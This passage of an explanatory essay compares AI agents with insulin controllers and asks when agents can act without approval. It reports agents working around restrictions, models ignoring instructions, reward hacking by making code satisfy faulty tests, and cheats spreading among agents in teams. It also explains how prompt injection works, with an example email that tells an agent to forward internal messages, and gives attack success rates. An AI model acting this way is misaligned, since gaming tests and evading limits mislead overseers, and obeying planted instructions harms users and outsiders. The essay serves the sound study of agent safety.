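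A small insulin trial suggests that such a division of labor can work. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management Among Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 32 adults to ordinary care or to a program on a smart speaker. The program asked about their blood sugar and insulin use, and told them how to change their once-daily dose under a plan their clinician had set. Over eight weeks, 13 of the 16 people with the speaker reached their glucose target, compared with 4 of the 16 in ordinary care. The speaker group typically reached a suitable dose in 15 days, while most of the ordinary-care group hadn't reached one by the end of the trial.

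The speaker didn't use a modern language model, and 32 people are too few to reveal rare harms. Still, the trial measured whether patients' health improved, which the Utah pilot hasn't done. Eight weeks was long enough because each morning's glucose reading showed how well the previous doses had worked. There was also plenty of room for improvement, since ordinary care adjusted the dose much less often.

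A prescription renewal produces no continuous feedback. After the agent approves 90 days of a blood-pressure drug, it normally gets no new information about the patient until she asks for more. Limits on the renewal don't make up for this. A 90-day maximum restricts how many pills she gets, but they can harm her on the first day if her kidneys have failed since her last appointment.

| Condition | Insulin controller | Utah renewal agent | ADVOCATE, as planned |
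|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow action space | **Met.** One drug, and one number per cycle | **Met.** Renew a listed drug for up to 90 days, or don't | **Partly met.** One disease, but several drugs and doses that interact |
| Continuous feedback | **Met.** A reading every few minutes | **Not met.** Usually nothing until the next request | **Partly met.** Weight can show a diuretic's effect in a day, but other drugs need blood tests or months |
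| Measurable outcomes | **Met.** Time in range, time below 54 mg/dL and HbA1c | **Weak so far.** Mostly agreement with the company's own doctors | **Possible.** Hospital stays and deaths are easy to count but slow to accumulate |
| Hard limits | **Met.** Caps on each dose and on active insulin | **Partly met.** Limits on the drug and the supply, but not on whether the drug still suits the patient | **Depends on the design.** A separate rule system like Updoc's could enforce dose ranges and required tests |
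| Staged trials | **Mostly met.** Simulation, clinic and home, though the first pivotal trial had no control group | **Partly met.** Three phases, with no comparison group or passing scores | **Planned.** Trials in parallel with normal care, then FDA review |

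## Where does the comparison fail for open-ended agents?

Suppose a company recreates all five conditions as well as possible for an agent that buys its office supplies. The agent has only a few tools, staff check deliveries promptly, and the company tracks costs and shortages. Outside software caps pending orders, and the agent has passed simulation, parallel running and a limited release. It would still differ from an insulin controller, and most of the differences grow as the company widens the agent's job.

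### A sentence in place of a number

An insulin controller gets its goal as a number, such as 110 mg/dL, and calculates its error by subtraction. The purchasing agent might get a sentence such as "Keep us in printer paper and bring the cost down," and has to work out what would satisfy the manager who wrote it. It might stay under the caps even if it ordered a year's supply at a bulk discount, switched to a cheaper paper that jams the printers, or dropped a supplier the company has promised to keep.

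The agent may also set itself intermediate goals. It might decide to renegotiate the contract to bring the cost down. To do that, it might look up how much each department prints, which could lead it into records the manager never had in mind. A predictive insulin controller also plans ahead, but every step of its plan is another dose of insulin.

Interpretation also has advantages. A controller with a target of 110 keeps to it even when the wearer is about to run a race, unless she changes the setting. If an agent has read that the office is moving in March, it can infer that buying a year's supply of paper is a bad idea, and it can ask if it isn't sure.

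Agents are getting better at avoiding unintended outcomes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. Under OpenAI's usual policy on when to ask for approval, GPT-6 Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase or a data leak, 3.0 percent of the time, compared with 8.0 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so unintended outcomes should be less frequent in ordinary work.

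An agent asks for clarification only when it detects an ambiguity, so it won't ask if it has confidently misread the instruction. Having the user approve the agent's plan before it starts catches some of these misreadings. An insulin controller doesn't need that step, because a glucose target of 110 mg/dL has only one meaning.

### Limits that an agent can reason about

Some insulin controllers include the dose cap in their calculation, but only as a number the dose can't exceed. The calculation can't produce a different cap or a different way of lowering glucose. A language model, by contrast, has learned from a great deal of text about computers and organizations, so it can treat a limit as an obstacle to finishing its task.

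Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra report that agents have sometimes worked around restrictions, generally to finish the user's task.

This changes how good a limit has to be. Suppose an oversight leaves 1 in 10,000 possible courses of action uncovered. A system whose errors have nothing to do with the limit will hit that gap about once in 10,000 errors. A system that meets the limit and then tries 500 other ways to do the same task will find it with probability

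$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{500} \approx 0.05$$

or about one time in 20. If the system's knowledge leads it to try the likeliest gaps first, the chance is higher. A pump manufacturer can therefore tolerate some gaps that an agent's developer can't.

Still, a limit outside the agent doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. If the company never gives the agent access to its bank account, the agent can't pay anyone from it, whatever it infers about the rules. Removing an ability is safer than forbidding its use, especially since models sometimes ignore an instruction even while citing it in their reasoning, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) from MIRI, a research institute that warns about advanced AI. But people want general agents for abilities, such as running commands, that can't be removed without losing most of the benefit.

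An agent that understands its limits also has advantages. A controller at its cap can only sound an alarm, but if the purchasing agent can't afford a printer this week, it can schedule the order for next week or ask the manager for a larger budget.

### Opponents

Errors in glucose readings are accidental, but someone who wants to misuse an agent can choose exactly what it reads, often just by sending an email. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives both the user's request and the outside material as text, and has no fully dependable way to tell which parts to obey.

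Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages. When a user asks an agent to summarize her inbox, the agent reads those instructions along with everything else. If the attack works, the agent forwards the messages as if she had asked it to.

In 2019, Medtronic recalled some older MiniMed insulin pumps because someone nearby could have connected to them wirelessly and changed their settings. That attacker would have had to break into a device, but many agents read strangers' messages as a normal part of their work, so an attacker can put instructions in a message. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are already developing tools to do this.

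*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with a \$40,000 prize pool in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In one scenario, the attack had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary.

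Attacks sometimes succeeded against every model. The success rate was 0.5 percent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant, and 8.5 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The competitors could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause, so an attacker without that information would do worse. But successes continued at a fairly steady rate. At 0.5 percent per attempt, an attacker needs only about 140 attempts to have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

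Newer models resist known attacks much better. Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, now maintains a set of about 1,800 attacks drawn from such contests. With up to 15 tries per scenario, they succeeded 27.0 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 8.5 percent against GPT-6 Astra and 1.0 percent against Claude Fable 5.1. Attackers also improve, however, and Anthropic's other tests of Fable 5.1 give a wider range of results:

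| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, up to 15 tries per scenario | 1.0% | Not reported |
| Coding, against an automated attacker trained on the same tasks | 56.9% of tries | 12.8% of tries |
| Web browsing, with attacks developed on an older model | 2.6% of tries | 0%, in 110 scenarios |

The coding test is deliberately harsh because it lets the attacker practice on the exact task, which a real attacker rarely gets to do. Every successful attack involved a request that Anthropic's system had passed to an older model after a filter flagged it as possibly related to hacking. Fable 5.1 resisted every attack in the requests it answered itself. That is encouraging about the newer model, but a customer depends on the whole system, including the older model.

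Other evidence also suggests that attacks have become hard. Willison (2026) describes a test in which people emailed an assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6 to try to trick it into revealing a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent random draws, the rule of three would put the success rate below 1 in 2,000, but attacks never fully meet that condition.

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the company advises treating an agent like a customer service employee. A store expects some customers to lie to its staff, so it limits the refunds staff can give, however convincing the lie.

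Developers can also keep planted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions, as when the shopping agent received only two numbers per review. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports on a version of this defense for teams of agents. No attack succeeded on one benchmark. On another, the agents' task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than with safeguards applied to each agent separately.

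These designs rely on separating instructions from information. An assistant whose job is to do whatever colleagues ask by email can't separate them, because the email is the instruction. Only limits on the assistant's actions help in that case, and whoever sets them has to assume that some requests are fraudulent.

### What agents pick up from one another

One person's insulin pump controller doesn't affect another person's, but AI agents often work in teams and read each other's output, so one agent's behavior can change another's.

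Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by making the code return whatever answer the faulty test expected.

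Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which labeled each piece accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

The teammate's example explains only part of the gap in cheating between agents working alone and agents in teams. Agents in teams were also told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and that sentence by itself led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat. An experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the record gives a cleaner comparison. Going from none to one raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9 to 86 percent for the older GPT-4.1.

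Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents copy cheats because an "accepted" label works as permission and because the record shows them a working method, which it does even when the cheat was rejected.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabeled work of six neighbors. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. The cheating didn't always persist. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

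The effect depends on the model, which is the most hopeful result. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The timing of a warning also matters. When the cheat had no label, one warning from an honest agent cut the number of cheaters from 61 of 80 to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

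Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems. But a similar pattern arose without a planted cheat when Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 open problems. Clark (2026) recounts in *Import AI 472* that one agent found a flaw in the grading system. The exploit spread through a shared library of successful work, and later through messages between agents. Some initially reluctant agents adopted it under competitive pressure, while others reported it. The agents had a tool for sending complaints, but nobody was actively monitoring it.

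These results weaken the case for testing agents one at a time. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* calls safety "non-compositional", meaning that individually safe agents don't necessarily make a safe group. A trial of 3,000 lone agents would have given a reasonable estimate of how often GPT-5.6 Luna cheats alone, but a very poor estimate of how often it cheats in a team. Developers can test the whole team and, as Vaid recommends, label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. They would have to test again whenever someone adds a new kind of agent.

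### Harm to people who never agreed

A patient who chooses an insulin system bears its risks, gets its benefits, and can take it off. When an agent makes a mistake, the harm often falls on someone who never chose to use it. The Philadelphia police had no part in Anthropic's test, but they received a false tip because of it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents joined an attack on an outside company, the AI platform Hugging Face, according to METR (2026).

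This affects how much authority people will choose to delegate. Let $b$ be what an agent saves its owner per task, $h_o$ the average cost of its mistakes to the owner, and $h_t$ their average cost to everyone else. Delegating pays for the owner if $b > h_o$, but it is worthwhile overall only if

$$b > h_o + h_t$$

Suppose an agent saves a store \$2 per refund request, but its errors cost the store \$0.50 and customers \$3 per request. The store gains \$1.50 on each request, but the store and its customers combined lose \$1.50. Trials and caps won't correct this if the store designs them around its own costs.

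Insulin dosing can also harm people who didn't consent to the risk themselves. A driver whose glucose drops too low can hit a pedestrian, and parents consent on behalf of small children. Societies allow many activities that endanger outsiders, such as trucking, and use liability and insurance to make the operator pay for the damage. Utah's regulators applied the same idea when they proposed lifting Doctronic's cap on damages for prescription renewals.

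Liability works best when the victim knows about the harm, can trace it and can prove how large it was. A customer may never learn that an agent wrongly refused her refund or leaked her address. The agent's owners could at least count harm to outsiders in their trials and give outsiders an easy way to report it. With an insulin pump, most information about harm comes from the wearer.

### The same fault in every copy

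If an update causes an AI model to misapply a tax rule, the error can affect every company that uses the model, whereas an accountant who makes the same mistake harms only her own clients.

Suppose 10,000 companies each run one agent, and each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, about ten agents will fail each day, and almost never more than 25. If the failures all come from one shared fault, no agents fail on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 10,000 fail on the remaining day. The average is ten failures a day in both cases, but nobody has enough staff to handle 10,000 at once.

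A single software fault can affect many insulin pumps at once, just as it can affect many agents. Tandem's faulty phone app drained many people's pump batteries, but one wearer's dead battery did not affect anyone else's glucose. Agents, however, can make each other's errors worse. If 10,000 purchasing agents misread the same notice as a warning of a paper shortage, they may all order extra paper that morning and cause a shortage. Their next stock check would then seem to confirm the warning.

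An attacker can exploit the similarity between copies by sending one malicious email to thousands of inboxes. Using models from different companies helps only partly. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks in their test set that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models. Between 44 and 81 percent of them succeeded, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked against Qwen3 VL, a more vulnerable model, worked against Opus 4.5. A second model is therefore most useful as a check if it is at least as resistant to attack as the first.

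Developers can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it in stages. If 1 percent of the 10,000 companies get it a week early, a fault that appears immediately will affect 100 of them. But a fault that stays hidden until someone finds the right attack will get through the early stage and reach everyone. A shared model is easier to fix, though, because the developer can correct all the copies in a day, which is impossible with 10,000 accountants.

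### Should only narrow agents have authority?

One possible conclusion is that only agents with a small, fixed job should act without approval. A narrow job reduces several of these differences. A refund agent that receives an order number and a reason from a fixed list has little to interpret, and an attacker has little room to plant instructions.

Keeping an agent narrow helps less with the other problems. A narrow agent can still harm customers who never agreed to its use, and a bad update can still break every copy at once, as one did with Tandem's app. A team of narrow agents can also be dangerous, since together they may have the same powers as one general agent. And some broad work carries little risk, such as rewriting code in a copy that the user will review.

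Supporting the rule would require showing that broad permissions themselves cause serious harm even with the other protections in place. The best evidence would come from giving one model a set of real tasks, with narrow permissions for a random half and broad permissions for the rest, and counting both the harm and the unfinished work. If serious errors occur in 2 tasks per 1,000 with broad permissions and 1 per 1,000 with narrow ones, a reliable comparison needs about 23,500 tasks in each group. A large company could run that many, but studies of confined coding agents have so far focused on the drawbacks of confinement.

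### Can competence replace the conditions?

Comparing agents with human professionals may lead to the opposite conclusion. A family doctor can prescribe hundreds of drugs, may not see the patient again for six months, and often never learns whether a decision was right. Patients accept this because she has passed exams, worked under supervision for years, and can lose her license. Perhaps an equally competent agent needs no tighter conditions than she does.

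Professionals work under more of the five conditions than this suggests. Doctors train in stages, pharmacists check their prescriptions, and many bank employees need a second signature for large payments. OpenAI's advice on prompt injection is to start with the controls a person in the agent's position would have.

Competence could plausibly replace a narrow action space better than it could replace feedback or hard limits. A skilled person can handle a wider range of actions than a novice, so skill is a reason to allow more actions. But skill can't supply missing feedback, such as a potassium result for a heart-failure patient whom nobody has tested. Hard limits also remain useful, because they stop the rare slips that skilled people still make.

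OpenAI's workplace tests happen to compare two models with and without one such condition, the policy on when to ask for approval:

| Unintended outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| All kinds, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorized transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

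The policy made a large difference to the older model but very little to the newer one overall, as one would expect if better judgment can replace a rule. But when spending money was involved, the rule still prevented more than a third of the newer model's errors.

General ability is a less reliable guide to behavior under attack. Across the 13 models in the competition, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation ($r = -0.31$) between scores on a hard science test and the success rate of attacks, and it could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 percent against Kimi. How a company trained its model seemed to matter more. These models are about a year old, and much more capable ones may still resist attacks better. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist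 such manipulation better than a person would.

Even an agent with a professional's judgment would work faster than a professional. Anthropic points out that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. A clerk who misunderstands the refund policy at nine in the morning might make 60 wrong decisions before a supervisor notices at five. A thousand copies of an agent, each working at the clerk's speed, would make 60,000. A limit on each decision may be enough for a clerk, but the copies would need a limit on their combined total.

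Exams are also weaker evidence of an agent's competence than of a person's. A person who passes a medical exam has usually mastered the easier skills that the exam takes for granted, but the best models still fail some questions that most people find easy. To show that competence can replace a condition, a developer would need to test the agent on unfamiliar tasks, under attack and in teams, and then relax one condition at a time where mistakes would do little harm.

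Caps are a convenient place to start. Each time the cap blocks an order, someone can judge whether the order would have been a mistake. If 300 blocked orders all turn out to be sensible, then by the rule of three, probably fewer than about 1 in 100 such orders would be bad, and the company has a reason to raise the cap. The company should first plant some fraudulent requests among the real ones, because 300 sensible orders placed for honest colleagues don't show how the agent would respond to a dishonest one.
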